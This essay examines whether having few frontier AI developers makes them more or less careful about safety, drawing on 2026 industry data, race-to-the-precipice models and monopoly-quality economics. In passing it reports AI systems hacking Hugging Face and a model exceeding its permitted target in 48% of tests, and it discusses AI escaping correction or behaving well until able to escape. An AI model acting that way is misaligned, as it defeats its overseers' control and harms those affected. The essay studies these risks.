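# Does concentrated power make AI developers more or less careful about safety?

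## Who controls frontier AI, and why a developer pays for safety

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Building them takes so many specialised chips, so much electricity and such scarce expertise that only a few companies, most of them American, manage it. The safety of these systems depends heavily on how much money, computing power and staff those companies choose to devote to it, and on how long they are willing to delay a product for more testing. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether concentrating power in so few companies leads developers to devote more or less to safety.

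Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, faced this choice in November 2026, when both had unreleased models far stronger than anything they sold. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could release those models safely. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

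Every option has a drawback for a developer in that position. If it releases the model, it earns revenue and keeps up with its rivals, but the public is exposed to any faults the tests missed. If it delays, it loses sales and perhaps first place. Keeping the model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the company still runs a system it may be unable to control, and gains abilities that nobody outside has. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit. The developer's choice will depend partly on how close its rivals are and partly on who could penalize it for a mistake.

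### The frontier in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) observes that the contest for the best model is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The three are close. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) still ranked Fable 5.2 first, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind. But the order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks from fields such as chip design, law and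 biology, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first.

Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them, are behind these three. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a proprietary model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's public models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in some skills. For hacking and related abilities it is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These figures compare only public models, and the leading companies have stronger private ones, so the real gap is probably larger.

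China's industry is less concentrated, with many companies a few months behind the frontier. Gul counts dozens with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 without any chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.

Hardware is much more concentrated. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of total capacity. US export controls hold back Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly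 one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick), with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They identified cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and combined this with chip sales data. Their central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger is one of China's largest sites, though two others may match or slightly exceed it. Comparing the two sites overstates the national gap, because the United States as a whole has closer to seven times China's capacity than fourteen times.

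Companies that build frontier models also don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google's AI division 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google may well have been ahead of OpenAI. Google's division uses its parent's chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, sometimes from competitors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from a rival developer for up to $15 billion a year. The same analysis found that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, with OpenAI and Anthropic together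 using 15 to 20%. Their combined share is rising, and if the two companies quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years.

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the standard economic explanation for why so few developers lead frontier AI. Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the first sale, while serving one more customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Such an industry tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition behind the frontier, and this has happened. At the frontier, the tendency has so far produced three leaders rather than one, and OpenAI, the clear leader when they wrote, now has to compete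 for first place.

### Three meanings of concentration

People use "concentration" for at least three conditions. A developer may have few rivals. It may have a large lead over the next developer, in time or capability. Or it may be free from outside pressure, meaning that customers, rivals, staff, investors, courts, regulators and voters lack the power to penalise it.

Few rivals, a secure lead and freedom from outside pressure often occur together, but a developer can have one without the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have very few rivals at their own level, and neither has a secure lead. Two evenly matched companies may feel more hurried than one company a year ahead of forty imitators, even though the second market is far less concentrated by number of competitors. A developer with the best model in the world could still be under pressure if it rents its computers from a competitor that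 can decline to renew the contract. Conversely, a secret military project with a foreign rival close behind has no secure lead, but it has no customers or press to answer to, and perhaps no court.

Developers also can't easily tell whether they are ahead, because the strongest models are unreleased. Each has to guess how advanced its rivals are and will act on that guess, so a company that is six months ahead but thinks it is level will act as if it had no lead.

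### Reasons to pay

The plainest reason is survival. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could destroy the company, or kill the people who run it.

Safety can also be part of making a product work. Customers will not hand tasks to a system that does things they did not ask for, so developers advertise that their models stay within bounds. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built after the company's AI systems hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to touch. An earlier model, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI presented this as a reason to delegate more work to the model. Customer demand therefore gives developers a real reason to prevent failures, but only those that buyers notice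 and mind.

Reputation works in a similar way, but its effects last longer. A bad accident can drive customers away for years, provided they learn of it and have an alternative.

The law can also give developers a reason to pay for safety, through liability and regulation. Liability means that a court can make a developer pay for damage, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to change what it does. Gul recounts that ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance after film studios threatened to sue. But liability is limited, because no company can pay out more than it owns. Regulation can act before any damage occurs, by requiring tests or forbidding a release, but there is little of it so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for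 managing frontier risks in 2025. It noted that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write some of them into law.

Staff matter because few people can build these systems. They can leave for a competitor, refuse work, or talk to journalists, as the people who spoke to Mills did. The last motive is conviction. Some founders and executives care about safety whether or not it is profitable. This motive is the hardest to verify from outside because, until safety becomes expensive, a company that cares about it will publish much the same documents as one that only wants to appear to care.

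Reputation, liability, regulation and staff all work through other people who have some hold over the developer. Survival and conviction do not.

### Who bears the harm

All these motives leave out what economists call an externality, which is harm that a choice does to others and that the chooser therefore tends to ignore.

Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on two more months of testing, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 2%. The accident would do $50 billion of damage, with $5 billion falling on the developer in lost sales and court awards and $45 billion on everybody else. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $500 million to the world (1% of $50 billion), five times what the testing costs. But it is worth only $50 million to the developer, half the cost of the testing, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it.

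Let *r* be the reduction in risk from a precaution, *c* the cost of the precaution, *d* the developer's own loss if things go wrong, and *e* the loss to everyone else, which is the externality. The developer pays for the precaution when *r* × *d* is greater than *c*, but the precaution is worth having when *r* × (*d* + *e*) is greater than *c*.

Concentration can change both sides of the developer's calculation. If a close rival would take its customers during the delay, *c* might be $400 million instead of $100 million, so having few rivals or a long lead makes caution cheaper. Outside pressure affects *d*. If a court made the developer bear more than $10 billion of the damage, testing would become the better choice in the original case, while a developer that no court could reach would have even less reason to test than before.

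How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as the loss of jobs. For understanding a developer's incentives, it is more useful to distinguish loss of control from harm to others. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend and escapes correction, and the developer suffers along with everyone else. Harm to others, which includes misuse, abuse of power and lost livelihoods, falls mainly on people outside the company. As a small example, Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If criminals did the same, Firefox's users would bear the losses, and Z.ai would lose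 little unless somebody made it pay.

Loss of control makes *d* large whether or not anyone outside can punish the developer. A company that would lose $1 trillion should be willing to pay up to $10 billion to cut the risk by one percentage point, so it should readily spend the $100 million on testing. But the rest of the world may have far more at stake. If everyone else would lose $100 trillion, the same cut is worth about $1 trillion, and the developer would still pay no more than $10 billion. The developer also has to believe in the danger. If its executives think the testing removes only a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, the benefit to the company falls to $100 million, which is no more than the testing costs, and they have no clear reason to do it.

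So the same change in the industry could make developers more careful about losing control of their systems and less careful about what those systems do to other people. Vipra and Korinek thought a concentrated market might let producers take better account of safety risks, because they would be under less pressure to hurry. They also thought it would weaken market discipline, so regulators would have to enforce quality.

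There are four views on this question. Some argue that having fewer rivals would make a developer more careful, because no one would be close enough to overtake it if it slowed down. Others argue that competition rewards safety, since customers, employees and regulators can favour the safest developer. A third view is that power removes the pressure to be careful, because a dominant developer no longer has to answer to the people it might harm. Finally, some expect powerful developers to pay for safety when it matters, because by then they will see the danger and have a lot to lose themselves.

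## The case that fewer rivals would be more careful

A developer that spends two extra months testing a model gives its rivals two months to catch up or pull further ahead. People who favor fewer frontier developers think this is the main reason companies take risks that frighten their own staff. A company that fears losing control of its systems may still decide not to wait, because a competitor could build the same system a few weeks later with no more care. The cautious company would then face the same catastrophe and would also have lost its customers. Without a competitor, the extra testing would cost it only two months of revenue.

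*Should there be just one western AGI project?* considers merging the Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The essay gives the standard argument that when there are several projects, each has a reason to move before the others, which may be strong enough to make them neglect safety. Wioletta Dziuda, who studies the question at the University of Chicago, put it more bluntly in a 2026 article from the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris: "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

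The argument is mostly about loss of control. A company without rivals would also give up less to prevent misuse, but it would gain no more from doing so than a company with rivals. The three models below all assume a catastrophe that ruins every developer at once.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

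A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, not the external loss in the earlier formula. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Only the top two matter. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them, and suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to give up enough safety to make up the gap, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up is indifferent when

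*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the gap divided by enmity, or at complete safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*. If it were any safer, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking, while being less safe would add risk without benefiting the leader. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, the same gap gives an 80% chance of disaster.

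The number of teams affects Δ/*e* only through Δ, the gap between the top two teams, which tends to be smaller when there are more teams. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the top two teams are on average 1/(*n* + 1) apart. With *e* = 1, the leader's average safety is also 1/(*n* + 1), and the expected risk of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five.

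In the model, adding a second team raises the risk far more than adding any later team. A lone team has nobody to outrun, so it gives up no safety and its risk is zero. Going from five teams to four lowers the risk only from 83% to 80%. Taken literally, the model strongly supports having a single developer but gives little reason to merge a few companies in a crowded field.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows even its own capability, the risk in the same example is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever it sees that the second team is close. If each team knows only its own capability, the two-team risk at an enmity of *e* = 1 is 67%, the same as with full information, but at *e* = 0.5 it is 56%, compared with 42% with full information. The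 risk with no information is never higher than in either of the other two cases. Frontier developers, who can only guess at each other's unreleased models, are somewhere between having no information and having full information.

Adding teams makes the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high µ). Only weak teams then find it worth taking risks, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. If the same teams could see each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 8% for two teams to 19% for five.

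Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. Halving *e* among five teams in the original example cuts the risk from 83% to about 67%, as much as cutting the number of teams to two would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model so that the winner has to give away part of its profits. If the teams value those donations as highly as their own success, a pledge to give away half has the same effect as halving *e*, because teams have less to lose if a rival wins.

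The model is very simple. Each team sets its safety level once, whereas a real developer can speed up or slow down as it watches the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such adjustments. The only drawback of precautions in the model is that they slow a team down. It is also hard to say what a capability of 0.7 would mean at a real company, so the percentages are useful for comparing cases, not as forecasts.

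### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model that drops the assumption that safety is free. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays the AGI. If the industry's total resources stay constant but more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

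They also identify a critical number of firms above which all the firms keep racing, although reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. Below that number, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to be better off for it.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that success is worth 50 to the winning firm and that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With three firms, the chance of catastrophe is 32%, and winning is worth 0.68 × 50 − 0.32 × 100, or 2. With a fourth firm, the chance rises to 35% and winning is worth 0.65 × 50 − 0.35 × 100, or −2.5, so all four firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

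But no firm can bring that about by leaving. A firm that drops out still faces the 32% risk created by the other three, an expected loss of 32. If it stays, the risk rises to 35%, but its one-in-four chance of winning lowers its expected loss to about 27, so it stays. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that because firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

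Dziuda and her co-authors think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn the public about catastrophe while investing billions in the systems they warn about. It also means that frightening a developer may not make it more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a starker version of this result with a different method, which economists use to value the option of delaying an investment. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", competitive pressure makes firms deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by it and however large the catastrophe would be.

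The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving each firm more money or chips always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can invest in both safety and capability. Above the critical number, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one.

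This result strengthens the case for fewer rivals, because consolidation normally leaves each remaining company with more resources. When two developers merge, for example, the new company has the chips of both. In this model, it would use some of them for safety, provided that few enough firms remained. If it used them only to go faster, having one fewer rival might benefit the public very little.

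It is hard to say how few rivals would be few enough, because the critical number depends on what each firm thinks AGI is worth and how dangerous it is, and no one can measure either. Three leading developers could be above or below that number.

### What a month of delay has to be worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models caution as willingness to wait. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, with another 5% going to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

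The hazard at any time is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a total hazard of 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Delay gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months running dangerous systems. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

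If one of *N* equally advanced labs takes a month longer, it gains *V*/*N*, because it produces only one *N*th of the industry's hazard.

Waiting has two costs. The lab receives its profits a month later, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize that goes to the market leader. Let κ be the proportion by which a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival. A lab that is level with the others wins with probability 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers this by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). If the prize makes up a fraction π of the industry's total value, that lowers what the lab expects to be worth by a proportion κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if

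*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The first term grows with *N* because each lab bears all the losses from its own delay but counts a smaller share of the resulting safety benefit when there are more labs. The second term reflects each lab's fear of losing the prize to one of the other *N* − 1 labs. Adding labs lowers the fraction π somewhat, but not enough to stop the hurdle from rising.

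Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month and κ at 0.075, so that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three labs, π is 0.5 and the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the labs, they would move together, none would gain or lose a place, and the hurdle would be only *r*. A single lab would face the same hurdle, because the formula reduces to *r* when *N* = 1.

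| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Five labs give the same 81% as four, because each lab can spend at most 95% on capability, with the other 5% reserved for safety.

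These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates of real danger. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three competing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability. The figure for three labs is therefore an input, and the model calculates how the risk changes as labs enter or leave. The size of that change depends on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between three racing labs and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

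The result for a single lab is hard to believe, because investors don't normally fund a company that spends 0.06% of its computing power on improving its product and waits almost six years. The lab does this in the model partly because Gan leaves out income from customers in the meantime, and partly because the lab accepts that the danger is as large as it is in the model. A monopolist whose executives thought the danger was slight would have much less reason to wait.

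The model is more useful for showing why the number of labs matters. If the prize went to a randomly chosen lab, so that a head start was worth nothing, three labs would run a risk of 12%, not far above the 6% for one. If a head start counted for half as much as Gan assumes, three labs would run a risk of 49%, slightly less than the 53% for two labs in the original case. Before concluding that fewer developers would be safer, we therefore most need to know how much developers think they would lose by coming second.

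### Does safety slow a developer down?

In all three models, safety slows a developer down. This is partly true, since testing takes time and engineers can't use the same chips for two jobs at once. But an AI system that oversteps its instructions is also a worse product, which is why OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's restraint to customers. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* made a similar objection to Armstrong's model, that teams may need to make AI safe, at least in some respects, for it to be effective in the real world. A developer that cut this kind of safety would fall behind.

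The objection doesn't apply to precautions against something that has never happened, such as a system that behaves well until it has the means to escape. For those precautions, the assumption seems about right.

Even when safety improves, competing developers may use some of the improvement to go faster. Gan tried making safety research 25% more productive. If the labs had kept to their old speed, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raised the share of computing power they used for capability from 50% to 61%, and the risk fell only to 66%.

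The case for fewer rivals also depends on developers being able to use the time they gain. If safety research made no progress, delay in Gan's model would only mean more months of exposure, and a single lab would have no more reason to slow down than three. This is a serious condition, because a developer with few rivals loses less by waiting but still gains little from it if it doesn't know how to make its systems safer.

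### Does the prize go to the first?

Recently, the industry hasn't looked much like a race for a single prize, since OpenAI has lost its clear lead and open-weight models follow the leading models within months. If being a few months ahead brings only a few months of extra sales, enmity in Armstrong's terms and κ in Gan's are both low, and the number of rivals matters less.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that when firms are unsure whether a technology is safe, each may hold back so that others try it first and reveal the dangers. Competition can then lead to less deployment than the firms would choose if they maximised their joint profit. The same model also produces a race to the bottom when moving first brings a large enough advantage, and this becomes more likely the more similar the firms' technologies are.

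Developers might answer that the final stage of the race will be different. Once AI can do most AI research, a company with a small lead could use its AI to improve its systems faster than its rivals can improve theirs, and the others might never catch up. Developers' behaviour depends more on whether they believe this than on whether it is true. A company that expects the next two years to decide the race permanently will act as if the prize goes to whoever is first, however often the lead has changed hands so far.

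### How many dangerous systems are there?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI is built, so there is always exactly one dangerous system. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops this assumption. Polborn later co-wrote the AGI race model, which reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about crowded industries.

In this model, each developer builds a system and decides how loosely to restrain it. Looser systems compete better, but a system that is too loose destroys everyone. No one knows where that threshold is, so the risk depends only on the loosest system in the industry. A lone developer has no rivals and would choose a safer level than competitors do. With two or more developers, any that is stricter than the loosest can relax its restrictions to match without adding to the danger. All of them therefore end up at the level the most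 reckless developer chooses.

In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers and falls as more join the race. Suppose that the gain from winning is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and that loosening the restrictions by 1% improves a developer's odds against a rival by about a third. His formula then gives a risk of 42% for two developers, 39% for three, 32% for five and 21% for ten. With many rivals, a slightly stronger system is unlikely to decide who wins, but a developer at the front still bears the full risk of going further, because its own death is just as bad for it however many others die.

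These are the best outcomes possible in the model. Another outcome is always possible, in which every developer drops all restraint, because a developer that was careful alone would lose the contest without making anyone safer. If a small advantage is decisive enough, that is the only possible outcome, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

Polborn's result differs from Gan's because danger adds up differently in their models. In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each new lab makes every other lab responsible for a smaller share of it and more willing to hurry. In Polborn's model, nobody's responsibility shrinks in this way, because the lab that goes furthest is responsible for the whole increase in risk.

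Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. In that version the hurdle is highest with three labs and then falls, and with five labs it is 7.5% a month, the same as with two. Each lab is as careful in a field of five as in a field of two, and the share of computing power that goes to capability falls as the field grows from three labs to five. But the industry has five dangerous systems instead of two, so total hazard is two and a half times as high. In all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, more labs meant more total risk.

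So fewer developers could make the world safer without any of them being more careful. That depends on whether each extra system adds a separate chance of disaster. If companies train their models differently and each model might fail for different reasons, the risks add up and Gan's account is closer to the truth. If they all use similar methods, their models are likely to fail in similar circumstances. Polborn's account is then closer, because one more company adds little danger unless it is more reckless than the rest.

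This disagreement affects whether a Western merger would make developers more careful. According to the essay on a single Western project, merging might reduce racing by less than it first seems. One reason is that Chinese developers would still be competing. If China responded by merging its own companies, two projects would remain. In the main version of Gan's model, the risk would then be 53%, down from 81% with four or five labs, but in Polborn's model, developers are most reckless when there are exactly two competitors.

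## The case that competition rewards safety

If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company can switch to another developer's model, provided there is one. The race models mostly leave this out. People who think competition is good for safety consider that a serious omission, because in most industries a reputation for dangerous products hurts business.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, set out the usual view among economists who study product safety. If companies know how safe their products are and buyers can find out, buyers will refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. Askell and her co-authors doubted that this pressure would be strong enough for AI, even together with reputation, liability and regulation.

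### How rivals put pressure on each other

The most direct pressure comes from customers. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* is sceptical about competition in general but accepts that it helps fix faults customers notice. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that were untrustworthy in ways neither company wanted, and whichever found a fix first would put pressure on the other. One chief executive promised on a Sunday that fixes were coming "asap, some today".

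Competitors also have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults. Their engineers can buy access to a rival's model, and if they can show a hospital that the model invents drug doses, they may win a customer. Under a monopoly, journalists, academics and regulators would have to do that work. But competitors can only test models that are on sale, not the stronger ones that companies keep to themselves.

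When developers compete, staff who object to one company's approach to safety can continue frontier work at another. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive said that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders were not taking safe development seriously. A monopolist's staff would have to give up frontier work if they resigned. Anthropic's founding also supports the opposing case, since it gave OpenAI another strong competitor to outrun.

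Finally, one company's standard can become the norm for the rest. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and has made it part of its strategy.

### Anthropic's race to the top

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safeguards to what its models could do. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a race "in which different industry players are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken," their safeguards.

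OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such plans. But *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months longer than Anthropic to publish its own. The essay argues that pressure to be safer doesn't stop every developer from acting unsafely, so the race also needs "lifting up the floor". How much this matters depends on how the risks from different developers combine. In Polborn's model, the system with the loosest standards determines the overall risk, so raising the standards of every developer but one doesn't reduce it.

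The standards that spread were also fairly cheap to meet. Anthropic reported that it could put its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place alone and at reasonable cost, but expected that those planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's revision in February 2026, argues that models can't plausibly be protected from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. The essay opposes doing either while competitors carry on. In the online discussion of the essay, a defender of the original policies wrote that they had always depended heavily on becoming regulation.

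Weaker safety norms can also spread between companies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed parts of the revised policy but worried that other companies would use the revision "as an excuse to weaken their commitments".

It is hard to say how much of this progress came from competition. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, mainly because it gave busy departments a common goal. A monopolist could adopt such a policy too. Most of Amodei's own examples of Anthropic's commitment to safety are things the market did not reward. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that research into the inner workings of models had no commercial value for about four years. He also said that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out,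 and that the delay had "real commercial consequences".

Customers sometimes reward a company for taking a stand. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But that stand was in the news, so customers could respond to it without judging how well Anthropic tested its models. In the same article, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

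### Which customers a monopolist listens to

The case for competition also depends on monopolists being worse at providing safety. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, and Sheshinski (1976) analysed the more general question of how a monopolist chooses the quality of its product. Safety that customers care about can be treated as one kind of quality.

A monopolist that charges everyone the same price can raise it only as far as its most hesitant buyer, the marginal customer, will accept. If an improvement is worth a lot to the other buyers but little to the marginal one, the monopolist can't charge much for it. Spence argued that this problem arises because prices don't reveal how much the other buyers value quality.

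Suppose a monopolist can sell a basic model as it is or first spend $30 on extra safety testing. It has two customers, and serving them adds no cost. The table shows what each customer would pay in two markets.

| Market | Customer | Basic model | Tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Marketing agency | $100 | $105 |
| First | Hospital | $140 | $180 |
| Second | School | $100 | $120 |
| Second | Software company | $160 | $162 |

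In the first market, the monopolist has to set a price that the marketing agency will accept. It earns $200 from the basic model and $180 from the tested one (2 × $105 − $30), so it skips the testing. Yet the testing would be worth $45 to the two customers together, more than the $30 it costs.

In the second market, the school is the hesitant buyer and cares more about safety. Testing lets the monopolist raise its price from $100 to $120, which increases its profit from $200 to $210. The monopolist therefore pays for the testing, even though the customers value it at only $22. In both markets, the monopolist would earn less by selling only to the keener customer.

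So a monopolist may supply too little safety or too much. *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Ellison, describes a second effect. Monopolists usually sell to fewer people, and those who still buy at the high price tend to care more about quality. This pushes quality up, while attention to the marginal customer often pushes it down. If all customers were alike, the monopolist would choose the quality level that was best for them.

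In the first market, a competitor could offer the hospital the tested model for $130. The hospital would be $10 better off than if it bought the basic model for $100, and the competitor would still earn $100 after paying for the tests.

The monopolist could also serve the hospital better by selling both versions, but it would then have a reason to make the cheaper one worse. The hospital would pay up to $140 for the basic model, so it gains $40 by buying it at $100. It will therefore pay no more than $140 for the tested version, which gives it the same $40 gain, and the monopolist's profit is $210. If the monopolist makes the basic model worse, so that the agency would pay only $90 for it and the hospital $110, the hospital's gain from buying it falls to $20. The monopolist can then raise the price of the tested version to $160, and its profit rises to $220. *Monopoly and Product Quality*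 (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) described this mechanism. Making the basic version worse is especially wasteful for software, because once the developer has paid for the tests, it could give everyone the safer version at no extra cost.

Sibly's *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (2003) argues that a monopolist is likely to undersupply quality that customers value but that doesn't lead them to use more of the product. Households value high water pressure because it helps to put out fires, but they don't use more water because of it. The water company therefore gains little from providing it and, under common assumptions about costs, provides too little. Protection against rare AI disasters is probably similar, since few people would use a chatbot more often because its developer had reduced a remote danger.

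The older economics therefore partly supports the claim that competition rewards safety. Askell and colleagues, drawing on Sheshinski, similarly concluded that a company able to keep out all competitors would probably have weaker market incentives for safety, but would still have some.

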